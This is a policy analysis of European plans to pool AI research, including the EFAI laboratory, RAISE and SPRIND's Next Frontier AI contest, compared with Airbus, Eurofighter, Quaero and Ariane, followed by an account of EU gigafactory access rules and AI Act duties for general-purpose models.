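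An "Airbus for AI" would combine national companies into one European producer, as Airbus did with aircraft makers. There seems to be no plan under that name with a budget and a governance structure. The closest proposal is Leicht's $500 billion "moonshot", which would train frontier models and absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere–Aleph Alpha. The two companies could perhaps keep selling products, but they would lose the people who train their models.

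### RAISE coordinates research

The EU's own scheme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is much less ambitious about models. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle : l’Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026) reports that RAISE will start with €107 million and reach more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The second figure is 28 times the first, so it probably includes EU research spending on AI well beyond RAISE.

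CFG sees RAISE as a way to coordinate and better fund Europe's existing research groups. Such a scheme leaves companies as they are and creates no new frontier developer. A single laboratory with €3 billion a year from the EU would have three times Mistral's current research budget, but RAISE is meant to support many groups.

France and Germany also pool research on a smaller scale. Elektroniknet's *DFKI und Inria gründen deutsch-französisches Zentrum für KI* describes a joint centre of two research institutes, Germany's DFKI and France's Inria. Its "project factory" is meant to turn research into marketable applications faster. The centre too would work alongside companies.

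### The laboratory launched in Paris

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) aims to combine public computing capacity with private investment in one research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it together with the European Commission, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office.

The laboratory will be a non-profit. Private partners have announced €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The difference of roughly €200 million may be the organisers' valuation of public computing time. Paperjam's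 *IA* reports that each country's contribution is still undecided, so the amount Germany will pay as a founder is not yet fixed.

Piotr Sankowski, who heads Poland's IDEAS research institute, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisory committees rarely decide what a laboratory trains. The control test depends more on who appoints the director and who can refuse the budget. The laboratory could count as an independent developer, even though governments founded it, if its own management chooses its projects, but not if each founding state can veto a training run.

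Accounts differ on what EFAI will produce. Telecompaper describes frontier models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes untried architectures, such as models of the physical world, which learn to predict how a scene or object will change. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* presents the venture as a way to foster start-ups. All three could be right if the laboratory works on new kinds of model and its researchers then leave to found companies.

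An earlier plan supports that reading. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes a "European Frontier AI Initiative" sponsored by France, Germany and the Commission. This public-private non-profit would develop frontier models and incubate "champions" until private capital could take them over. EFAI shares its initials, legal form and three sponsors with this plan, so it is very probably the same plan under a new name. The change from "frontier" to "future" may mean the founders have lowered their ambitions, or just that they want to avoid a direct comparison with OpenAI.

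If EFAI does hand over its successful projects to new companies, it could create more national champions. The founders would then have to agree on where to base each one, and seven governments would have reason to want it in their own country.

### How large a model could EFAI train?

Le Fil IA, whose articles AI agents write, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously and is ten times OpenEuroLLM's award, every year. On chips like JUPITER's, at the rates achieved in training the Swiss model Apertus, it would allow

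100 million chip-hours × (0.76 to 1.12) × 10^18 ≈ 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations a year.

A single run that used the whole year's allocation would therefore come close to the level Grok-3 passed in February 2025, but no research laboratory would spend everything on one run. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between 10 and 23 percent of research compute. The same shares would give EFAI's largest model 0.8 to 2.6 × 10^25 operations, about the same as Mistral Large 4.

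This is far more than any public project in Europe has had. If EFAI chose to build language models, it could become a second European developer of roughly Mistral's present size. But Large 4 is already more than six months behind the frontier, and EFAI will not start work until 2027. If EFAI builds only models of the physical world, it may do excellent research and still not count as a frontier developer, for the same reason that Black Forest Labs doesn't.

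Three founding countries host large EuroHPC machines (JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo). EFAI's allocation would be almost a quarter of all the chip-hours on those three, or nearly half of JUPITER's. New machines due in 2027 could supply part of it. Otherwise, the founders would be contributing time taken from other researchers.

### The eight-company pledge is a separate scheme

On the same day, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens would work together on AI projects. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) and other outlets reported this collaboration alongside EFAI, and the two are easy to confuse.

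EFAI and the companies' pledge are separate schemes. Governments founded EFAI to create a new laboratory, while the pledge commits existing companies to joint industrial projects. The Élysée published separate texts five minutes apart, first the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), which appears to be the companies' declaration, and then the EFAI statement. Hürriyet Daily News also lists the seven-country venture separately.

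Mistral takes part in three of the pledged projects:

- With ASML, it will develop European computing capacity for advanced AI models.
- With Airbus, it will use AI to help design, certify and build low-emission aircraft.
- With BMW and Siemens, it will develop AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations.

The first project matters most for frontier training. ASML would be helping a company in which it is already a large shareholder, and Mistral would not have to share the capacity with a hundred other users. The other two projects should bring Mistral revenue and industrial data, but they adapt AI to particular products.

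The group's German members are BMW, SAP and Siemens. None is a frontier developer, and Cohere–Aleph Alpha is not in the group, so in this scheme German industry is working with France's champion. BMW and Siemens have also promised, with Airbus and ASML, to create large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots. That would address Europe's dependence on American chip designs, though probably not for many years.

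Much of what the summit produced is still intention.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Private money for EFAI | €800 million over five years | Announced by the private partners |
| Public computing time for EFAI | Reportedly 100 million chip-hours a year | National shares not yet fixed |
| Start of EFAI's work | – | Target: second quarter of 2027 |
| Mistral and ASML's computing capacity | None announced | Pledge |
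| Chip design centres | None announced | Pledge |
| About 30 projects from 80 other companies | More than €3 billion | Presented at the summit |
| Commission's Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | None announced | In preparation |
| Extra European output from the eight companies' projects | Up to €150 billion a year by 2030–35 | Élysée projection |

Yehaiten (2026) rightly stresses in *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens* that the €150 billion is a projection. According to a headline on Le Fil IA, the eight companies' declaration on chips includes no sum. Without one, it is hard to tell which projects are new and which the companies would have carried out anyway.

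### Three designs

A joint laboratory could work alongside existing companies, grow out of one of them, or replace them. The table shows how many independent frontier developers the EU would have under each design. A developer counts as frontier here if it is no more than twelve months behind the leading developers, a loose standard that only Mistral meets in the EU today.

| Design | If it succeeds | If it fails | Closest real proposal |
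|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory beside the companies | Two or more | One | EFAI |
| A laboratory built around Mistral | One | One or none | None so far |
| Members give up separate frontier training | One | None | Leicht's moonshot |

A joint laboratory that operates alongside the national companies carries the least risk of reducing the number of European AI laboratories. If EFAI failed, Mistral would still exist. The main danger is that the two would compete for the same researchers. If EFAI spent half of its private money, or €80 million a year, on staff at €400,000 each including overheads, it could employ 200 people, enough to hurt Mistral if many came from there. But EFAI could also bring Europeans back from American laboratories, which would help Mistral when some of them later moved there.

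The "CERN for AI" proposed by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) would exist alongside national laboratories if companies kept training their own models, but would replace them if governments required companies to stop.

Building a laboratory around Mistral would save several years of recruiting and construction. The number of independent developers would stay at one, because Mistral already counts, but it would have more money. Germany would have to accept a French-run company as the common laboratory and would probably ask for a say in what it trains. If Mistral agreed, it would no longer make those decisions alone. The joint body could still count as an independent developer if it, rather than any single government, made the decisions.

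No current plan would replace national AI laboratories with a joint European one. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025) announces a partnership around existing companies, partly to develop software with built-in AI for public administration. The governments would be Mistral's customers and would gain no control over its research. Domyn's EUROPA consortium, which the European Commission chose to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, is also built around an existing company. Domyn is not yet near the frontier, so if EUROPA did well, the number of European developers there could rise from one to two.

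The third design, in which members hand over their training teams to a joint laboratory, is the riskiest. It would leave Europe with no developer near the frontier until the new laboratory produced a model at that level, which it might never do. A more cautious version would let companies keep training their own models until the joint model caught up, but the laboratory would then have to start without their best people.

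Germany is also paying for an alternative to all three. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs a contest called Next Frontier AI. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* presents the contest as a way to create three new European laboratories. Up to ten teams start, each can receive up to €25 million, and SPRIND eliminates some after each round. After two years, up to three remain, and SPRIND will help each raise up to €1 billion. If three new laboratories reached the frontier and Mistral stayed near it, the EU would have four developers at or near the frontier.

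The programme has €125 million in total, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). If three finalists received the full €25 million each, €50 million would be left for the other seven teams, about €7 million apiece. The teams still have to raise the €1 billion per finalist from investors. In 2026, Germany has backed a shared laboratory, a contest to create three separate ones and a merger led from Canada. This could be a sensible way to spread risk, or different ministries and agencies could have different plans.

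### The case for a single laboratory

CFG argues most strongly from scale. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. Few European countries would spend that much alone.

The argument is sound, but it supports a much larger laboratory than EFAI, because pooling seven countries' money achieves little if each contributes very little. EFAI's private money comes to €160 million a year, and its computing time would be worth another €200 million at €2 per chip-hour. The total of €360 million is about a third of what Mistral is spending on research and development in 2026, and about what Anthropic spends on compute in four days.

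CFG also expects a joint non-profit to do better work on safety. Commercial laboratories are under pressure to "release or perish", in CFG's phrase, while a non-profit could take time to make models that people can understand and control. It could also try research that companies avoid because the payoff is too uncertain.

However, the laboratory's sponsors may press it to compete. At the close of the conference where EFAI was launched, Macron said of Europe's contest with the United States and China that "we want to win this race". A director whose budget depends on governments that talk this way will feel some pressure to release models too. A laboratory working alongside the companies could also do the same safety research and publish it for all of them, so Europe could have this benefit without anyone giving up training models.

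A third argument is that fewer developers means less racing. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, each added competitor makes the others less willing to slow down. But Europe has only one developer near the frontier today, Mistral, so merging its efforts would not remove a current competitor. It would only prevent future ones, such as the winners of SPRIND's contest. And if the merged laboratory were much stronger than Mistral, American and Chinese developers might see it as a more serious rival.

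### The case against

Joint projects are slow to make decisions. CFG expected the Frontier AI Initiative to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late, and at the recent growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the cost of frontier development more than doubled in that time. CFG warns against governing by consensus, citing earlier European ventures, and wants technical experts on the board alongside politicians. It offers the British AI Safety Institute as evidence that a government can build a capable AI organisation quickly, although that institute was set up by a single government and EFAI involves seven.

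A single laboratory can also choose the wrong line of research. SPRIND, whose slogan is "We bet on the race not on the horse", instead runs a contest in which ten teams try different ideas. Jano Costard, who leads SPRIND's contests, told Euronews that global competition is moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market. A single site is also an attractive target for spies, and CFG lists theft among the main risks for a joint laboratory.

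The contest has the opposite weakness. A finalist that spent its entire €25 million renting chips at €2 an hour each could not quite repeat the main training run of Mistral Large 4, and would have nothing left for salaries. Ten teams can test ten ideas on small models, but someone will have to pay far more to find out which work on large ones. A contest followed by one large investment might combine both advantages, and SPRIND's plan comes fairly close to that if investors provide the billions.

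Forethought argues that a single American project would deprive customers of the benefits of competition and outsiders of the ability to check what the project is doing. This argument applies only partly to a joint European laboratory, because most European customers could still choose American or Chinese models. But armed forces and ministries that insist on a European supplier would have only one. Their own governments would also have founded it, which could make it awkward to complain about quality.

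Some people think Europe should not build a frontier laboratory of any kind. Max Junestrand, chief executive of the legal AI company Legora, calls the idea wishful thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). Legora was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion at the time, so a European AI company can be valuable without being a frontier laboratory. On the research side, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*) think Europe's best chance of catching up lies in specific applications, but they also warn that Germany's new partnership with Nvidia is no substitute for European hardware and software.

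That warning is the best reply to Junestrand. Applications such as legal research usually depend on a general model trained by someone else, and the American export order of June 2026 showed how quickly access to such a model can end. Open weights offer some protection, but less the further a downloaded model would fall behind before Europe could train a replacement.

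## What happened to national contenders when Europe pooled other technologies?

European governments have pooled money for expensive technologies since the 1960s, with different effects on national companies. Airbus replaced the separate makers of large airliners. France and Germany have twice failed to agree on a joint fighter. Their joint search engine split into two programmes, neither of which rivalled Google. Ariane was western Europe's only satellite launcher for three decades, but smaller rockets have since joined it.

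The contenders counted below are companies or consortia that can develop a complete product, such as a whole aircraft, and not only parts such as wings or engines.

### Airbus

In 1967, three western European companies were building medium-sized or large jet airliners: Sud Aviation in France, and Hawker Siddeley and the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) in Britain. West Germany had no such company. The European jets sold poorly compared with American ones. Hawker Siddeley built 117 Tridents, for example, while Boeing built more than 1,800 of the similar 727.

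In September 1967, France, West Germany and Britain signed a memorandum on developing a large airliner together. Britain withdrew in April 1969, and France and West Germany reached a firm agreement seven weeks later. They founded Airbus Industrie in 1970 to produce the A300, which entered service with Air France in 1974.

The partners in Airbus Industrie pooled one product but remained separate companies. Each built sections of the aircraft in its own factories, and Airbus Industrie sold the finished planes. Britain made the wings, Germany made much of the fuselage, and France made the cockpit and handled final assembly. The French and German partners eventually held 37.9 percent each, British Aerospace 20 percent and Spain's CASA 4.2 percent, so neither France nor Germany could outvote everyone else.

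Britain withdrew from the Airbus project but did not build a rival. BAC had designed one, the Three-Eleven, but in December 1970 the government refused to pay for it. Hawker Siddeley stayed in the Airbus project as a private contractor and made the wings. British Aerospace, which had absorbed both companies, became a full partner in 1979.

The partners stopped building competing airliners mainly because national airlines bought too few to repay the high cost of developing them. Each partner also had guaranteed work on the joint aircraft. The French company Dassault, which was not a partner, built its own short-range jet, the Mercure, but only one airline bought it despite French government support.

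The partners gave up only the products that competed with Airbus. British Aerospace kept making the 146, a smaller regional jet, and its successors for two decades while it owned a fifth of Airbus. But Airbus encouraged mergers within countries by insisting on dealing with a single organisation in each. Belgian companies formed a consortium, Belairbus, to meet that condition.

The French, German and Spanish partners did not merge into one company, EADS, until 2000. Governments wanted a group large enough to compete with the Americans, and the end of the Cold War had cut defence orders. The merger itself removed no contender, because the partners had been without large airliners of their own for years and the number of contenders had already fallen from three to one.

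### Why France left the joint fighter in 1985

Fighters took a different course because France had a company that could build one alone and a government willing to pay for it. By the early 1980s, Dassault had sold about 1,500 Mirage jets abroad and was developing a demonstrator, the ACX. Britain, West Germany and Italy had a rival design developed from their work on the Tornado.

Those four countries and Spain began negotiating a common fighter in 1983. Ritchie (2025), in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, an official Royal Air Force history, describes how the talks failed. By the summer of 1985, the main differences were these:

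| Issue | Britain, West Germany and Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Empty weight | 9.75 tonnes | 9.5 tonnes |
| Thrust per engine | About 90 kilonewtons | 84, later 86 or 87 |
| Main use | Air combat | Also ground attack and use on aircraft carriers |
| Management | Key posts shared among the countries | Design office in Paris, French technical director |

Each side's technical preferences matched its industrial interests. A lighter aircraft with less thrust suited France's carrier, Dassault's existing design and a new engine from the French manufacturer SNECMA. A heavier one suited the other air forces and gave Rolls-Royce a better chance of supplying the engine. These interests made a quarter of a tonne important, although Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, found it hard to believe that so small a difference could decide the matter.

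Delay also hurt France less than its partners. The British ambassador in Paris pointed out that Dassault could sell more Mirages while the talks continued, and use the time to develop the ACX. In July 1983, the head of British defence sales had already predicted that France would seek to lead the design and supply the engine. France had stayed in the earlier Jaguar project, where it led the design, but had left the British-led Tornado.

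West Germany badly wanted France in the project and kept proposing compromises. But Britain, West Germany and Italy went ahead without France, signing in Turin in the early hours of 2 August 1985. Britain and West Germany took 38 percent of the work each and Italy 24 percent. Spain joined in September, and the countries divided the work again to include it.

Ritchie relies heavily on British records, which may make French conduct look worse than it was. British officials had their own conditions, including an aim to block French leadership of the airframe. Still, the outcome is clear. The ACX became the Rafale, which first flew as a demonstrator in July 1986, and the joint project became the Eurofighter. There were two competing designs before the negotiations and two competing aircraft after them. (Sweden, which took no part, developed a third, the Gripen.)

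### What did a separate fighter cost?

Heseltine argued that a national fighter would cost 15 to 20 percent more to develop than a joint one. Ritchie accepts that sharing saved some money but finds that it also caused significant delays and costs. The Eurofighter needed approval from four governments instead of one, and each change could reopen negotiations over money and work. Ritchie cannot say how much of the predicted saving remained.

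IRIS's *FCAS* (2026), an analysis from a French foreign-policy institute, puts the Rafale programme at more than €50 billion for 178 aircraft and the Eurofighter at more than €90 billion for nearly 500. That is about €280 million per Rafale and €180 million per Eurofighter. The two totals may not cover the same things, so the gap is only a rough guide to the extra cost of building a fighter independently.

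The extra money got France an aircraft that fits its carriers, a company that can design the next fighter, and exports it does not have to share. Dassault has now built 316 Rafales, compared with the consortium's 611 Eurofighters. But the Rafale entered service in 2001 and won its first export order only in 2015, and it would probably not have survived that long without steady orders from the French state.

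### The same dispute forty years later

In 2017, Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter with accompanying drones and a secure data network. Spain joined later. Estimates put the cost of the whole programme at €100 billion. On 8 June 2026, German officials said that France and Germany had given up on the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

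Dassault again wanted to lead. Its chief executive, Eric Trappier, said in March that the fighter would die unless Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, accepted Dassault's management (Tran, 2026, *Coalition of the Unwilling*). The countries' needs also differed. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, and he questioned whether it needed a new piloted fighter at all.

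Dassault's export sales made compromise less attractive. Zanardi and Le Roy, in *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future*, use the joint project as an example of "coopetition", in which competitors cooperate on one product, and note that it stalled while Dassault kept selling Rafales abroad. A company whose own product sells well loses less by walking away than one that needs the joint product to stay in business.

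France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested over eight years would still help France develop a fighter (Space War, *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*). She had reason to say the money wasn't wasted, because she was defending a failed programme. But if she is even partly right, the joint project helped prepare a national one. France now plans to start work on a flying prototype in 2027 and develop the production aircraft from 2029 (Lausson, 2026, *Successeur du Rafale*).

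Paying for the aircraft could be harder. In July, Trappier said that Dassault could build it alone or find partners, possibly outside Europe, but he did not promise that the money was available, according to a report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. Airbus is courting Sweden's Saab, and there has been speculation that France could turn to Saab too.

Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, says the country cannot build a fighter alone. The aviation site aero.de reports in *Pistorius* (2026) that he expects Germany to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan or back an Airbus-led fighter for the early 2040s. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) describes a paper from his ministry that reportedly favours building with Sweden and Spain.

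Before the break, Europe had two next-generation fighter programmes, FCAS and the British-Italian-Japanese one. Provided France can afford to continue, Europe will still have two if Germany joins the British-Italian-Japanese programme, or three if Germany backs Airbus. Some pooling survives in either case. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reports that a German official told AFP the data network linking aircraft and drones would continue as a European system. The network is easier to share because each country can connect its own aircraft to it.

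### Quaero and Theseus

In 2005, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder announced Quaero, a Franco-German project in which companies and research institutes would pool their work on search technology to compete with Google. Within two years, the German government had left and started its own programme, Theseus.

The French partners concentrated on searching images, sound and video, while the German partners were more interested in software that interprets the meaning of text. Schröder had also lost office a few months after the announcement, and his successor had less reason to defend the plan. Since neither country had a strong search company to protect, a leadership dispute like the one over the fighter jets cannot fully explain the split.

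| | Quaero | Theseus |
|---|---|---|
| Government paying | France | Germany |
| Lead company | Thomson, an electronics group | Empolis, a software company |
| Public aid the Commission approved | €99 million | €120 million |
| End of programme | 2013 | 2012 |
| Main results | Research and tools for searching media | Research, prototypes and business software |
| General search engine to rival Google | None | None |

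Some German partners stayed in Quaero, so researchers kept cooperating after their governments had stopped. The only contender in this group was the French company Exalead, which ran a small search engine before it joined Quaero. In 2010, the software company Dassault Systèmes bought Exalead and used its technology mainly for business customers. That left no contender in the group, though Exalead's weak position against Google explains this better than pooling does.

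The split probably made little difference to the result. Public aid for both programmes came to €219 million, or roughly €40 million a year. Google spent $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007, more than thirty times that annual aid. A united programme would have faced almost the same gap. It would also have needed users, advertisers and a constantly updated index of the web, which a research grant does not provide.

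France's industrial innovation agency first supported Quaero. The government merged the agency into OSEO, a business-support body, in 2008, and OSEO later became part of Bpifrance, the public bank that now owns shares in Mistral. Mistral already sells a product, so this investment avoids one of Quaero's main weaknesses.

### Ariane

France and Britain had each put a satellite into orbit on a national rocket by the end of 1971. The British government had cancelled its rocket, Black Arrow, for its own reasons before the successful flight. France retired its rocket, Diamant, in 1975 to concentrate on Ariane, the shared European launcher. Ariane therefore replaced only the French contender.

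An earlier joint rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, with weak central management. France offered to take charge of the next attempt. It paid more than 60 percent of the cost of developing the first Ariane, and its space agency, CNES, managed the work. Ariane first flew in December 1979.

The European Space Agency (ESA) divided the work by a rule called geographical return. A country that pays 20 percent of a programme's budget can expect its companies to receive about 20 percent of the contracts by value. The rule helps governments justify the expense at home, but it can also stop the lead company from choosing the cheapest supplier, and it spreads production over more factories than the rocket needs. The matching contributions for AI gigafactories tie national money to a site rather than to each country's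 suppliers.

Other European contenders later joined Ariane. ESA's smaller Vega rocket, developed under Italian leadership, first flew in 2012. German start-ups then entered the market, including Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg. France has Latitude, an independent start-up, and MaiaSpace, which Ariane's manufacturer founded.

Isar reached orbit on 5 September 2026, on its second attempt, from Andøya in Norway. ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026) describes it as the first company in the agency's launcher competition to reach orbit. Its Spectrum rocket should eventually carry up to 1,000 kilograms to low Earth orbit. The largest version of Ariane 6 can lift about twenty times as much, so Spectrum can launch some of the small satellites that would otherwise fly on Ariane but cannot replace it.

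Several changes made room for the start-ups. Small satellites created demand for small rockets, SpaceX showed investors that a private company could succeed, and Ariane 6 first flew in 2024, four years late. ESA also began supporting competing companies instead of only one shared design. ESA's backing helped Isar, but private investors supplied much of the company's money.

Pooling may even have helped the newcomers. Decades of Ariane contracts kept rocket engineers and suppliers in work in Germany, which had never had a national launcher. CNES is also preparing the old Diamant launch site in French Guiana for several private rockets. A launch site open to competing companies is a much better comparison for a gigafactory than the shared rocket.

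### Counting the contenders

| Case | Who led | Did partners give up separate projects? | Contenders before | Contenders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | France and Germany, with shared ownership | Yes, for large airliners | 3 (1967) | 1 (2000) |
| Eurofighter and Rafale | Disputed | France refused | 2 designs (1983) | 2 aircraft |
| FCAS | Disputed | No | 2 programmes (2017–26) | 2 or 3 |
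| Quaero and Theseus | A different company in each country | They had little to give up | 1 (2005) | 0 |
| Ariane | France | France did | 2 (1971) | 1 (1979), 3 (2026) |

The fighter rows leave out Sweden, and the last figure for Ariane includes Vega and Spectrum. The table cannot show what would have happened without pooling. Hawker Siddeley and BAC might well have stopped making large airliners anyway, and Exalead would still have had to compete with Google.

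Pooling removed contenders when they were already weak and their governments would not pay for them separately. Britain's decision on the Three-Eleven is the clearest example. When a country had a working design and a government prepared to buy it, as France did with the Rafale, the national product could survive even if negotiations over a joint one failed.

Leadership mattered most to the country with the strongest company. France accepted joint projects that it led or co-founded as an equal, and twice failed to reach agreement when other countries would not accept Dassault's terms. Mistral gives France a similar position in AI today, so a joint laboratory that took over frontier training could lead to the same dispute.

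Germany has gained more from pooling because it often had less to give up. It had no large-airliner maker in 1967 and ended up with as large a share of Airbus as France. It also has no frontier AI developer now, so a joint laboratory could give it a share in one. This may partly explain Germany's much larger gigafactory pledge.

These cases are a much better guide to joint laboratories than to gigafactories. With Airbus, the fighters and Ariane, the partners pooled the final product, so a partner could hardly support both it and a direct competitor for long. Gigafactories pool an input that competitors can share, like a launch pad.

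### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country that leaves a joint fighter project can keep some research, but it still has to build factories, test aircraft and buy engines. Software is easy to copy, so members of a joint AI laboratory could each leave with the complete model, its code and its training data, if their agreement allowed it. A split could therefore produce two AI developers much faster than the Eurofighter talks produced two aircraft, though each developer would still need its own chips and staff to train the next model.

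Private capital also weakens governments' control. Only governments buy fighters, and large airliners needed state loans, so a minister could end a project by refusing to pay. Mistral gets most of its capital from private investors. Governments could found a joint laboratory without Mistral's consent but could not easily stop the company from training its own models. In this respect, pooling threatens a national AI company less than Airbus threatened airliner makers.

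The same private money makes national support less decisive. France supported the Rafale for fourteen years before a foreign country ordered it. Air forces normally keep a fighter for decades, whereas a business can change AI models in days. French ministries could buy a weaker French model out of loyalty, but their orders would not fund research on the scale that American companies can.

Dividing the work is also harder in AI. Airbus can build wings in Britain and fuselages in Germany, then assemble them in Toulouse, but a large training run works best on one cluster of closely connected chips. Partners could divide data collection, safety tests and later stages of training among several countries. But a strict rule that each country's money must go back to its own computing centres would leave each centre with a smaller machine.

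The biggest difference is that AI develops much faster. Eighteen years passed between the Turin agreement and the Eurofighter's entry into service in 2003, while AI companies replace their best models within months. The talks that ended in Turin had taken about two and a half years. If the cost of a frontier training run kept growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, as it has recently, it would be 9 to 23 times as high by the end of talks that long.

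## Can the EU set rules for developers through the compute it buys?

Europe could hold several frontier developers to the same limits, but the EU has little power to do this through the computing time it buys. Its access rules cover perhaps a twentieth of a gigafactory's capacity and deal mainly with who the user is rather than what the user's model can do. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers any general-purpose model that a company puts on the EU market, whoever owns the chips, though the law's largest gap is military use.

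### Conditions on gigafactory users

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the regulation behind the scheme, lets EuroHPC's Governing Board set the conditions for using the EU's own compute hours, with special rules for strategic and security projects. Users must be based in a member state or a country associated with certain EU programmes. Priority groups, such as public bodies and small companies with innovation projects, pay nothing.

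Because each host country decides who uses the hours it pays for, Germany could demand safety tests from developers while France demanded none.

| | EU's hours | Host country's hours | Commercial hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a large site at opening | About 5–8% | About 5–8% | About 85–90% |
| Who sets the access conditions | EuroHPC's Governing Board | National government | Operator |
| Free for small companies | Yes, for innovation projects | National choice | No |
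| Security screening of users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval for sensitive non-EU users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), users may come only from "like-minded countries", the same ones whose companies may bid. American users therefore qualify.

The Commission and the countries that pay for a site sit on its public oversight body, which approves sensitive agreements with non-EU users. A European company does not need the body's approval to train a dangerous model there.

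The tender requires each project to comply with the AI Act and EU data protection law. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. The regulation contains no safety test for models, so this promise depends mainly on the AI Act.

The regulation also has no express rule on when a user loses access. The oversight body can monitor who uses the site and suggest further measures. EuroHPC JU's early guidance mentions penalties and termination, but these apply to a consortium that fails to complete its project. A rule for cutting off users would have to come from the contracts with operators or from the Board's conditions for the EU's hours.

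The Board could adopt such conditions without unanimity, but it would need the EU's vote and the votes of at least 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of their total population. France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population, so they would need at least one more country to block a safety rule.

A threat to withdraw free compute hours would work well against a university group or start-up that cannot afford to buy its own. It would have little effect on Mistral, which trains in its own data centres. The EU therefore has the most influence over the developers furthest from the frontier.

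One access rule does affect what developers release. The EU may give free computing hours to projects that develop "open-frontier" models, and EuroHPC selects these projects through an EU-wide competition. The resulting models must be widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. This helps spread the benefits of public money, but it may also lead developers to publish their weights, which no regulator can reverse.

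### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Under the basic duties, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

The first two do not apply to free and open-source models unless they fall into the stricter category.

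The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

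Mistral Large 4, at an estimated 1 to 2 × 10^25 operations, is probably just over the threshold. Few users of the EU's gigafactory hours will reach it. At the rates achieved in training the Swiss model Apertus, 10^25 operations take about 9 to 13 million H100 chip-hours, worth €18–26 million at €2 an hour. In the first phase, the EU's hours for development and training at one large site come to

€200 million ÷ €2 ÷ 5 years × 0.6 = 12 million chip-hours a year.

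One developer would need roughly all of the EU's hours for a year to cross the threshold. The more widely the EU shares its hours, the fewer users will face the stricter duties. A commercial tenant that rented a whole large site at its opening could cross the threshold in about two weeks. The operator could easily see this in its billing records, but the regulation requires an annual audit of the EU's hours, not of the hours sold commercially.

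A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, they have cut it about elevenfold since the law entered into force in August 2024. A model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations today could match one that took 10^25 then. The Commission can change the threshold or add individual models.

### Who enforces it

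The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce these developers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In a serious case, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left these powers in place. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties concern particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and are separate from the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission originally proposed that the AI Office also supervise most products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chat assistant.

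Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral reaches its target of €1 billion in revenue, its maximum fine would be €30 million, about 1 percent of its latest funding round. An order to withdraw a model would be much more serious, because Mistral earns about three-quarters of its revenue in Europe.

### What these rules leave out

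The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. If a company later sells a military system for civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

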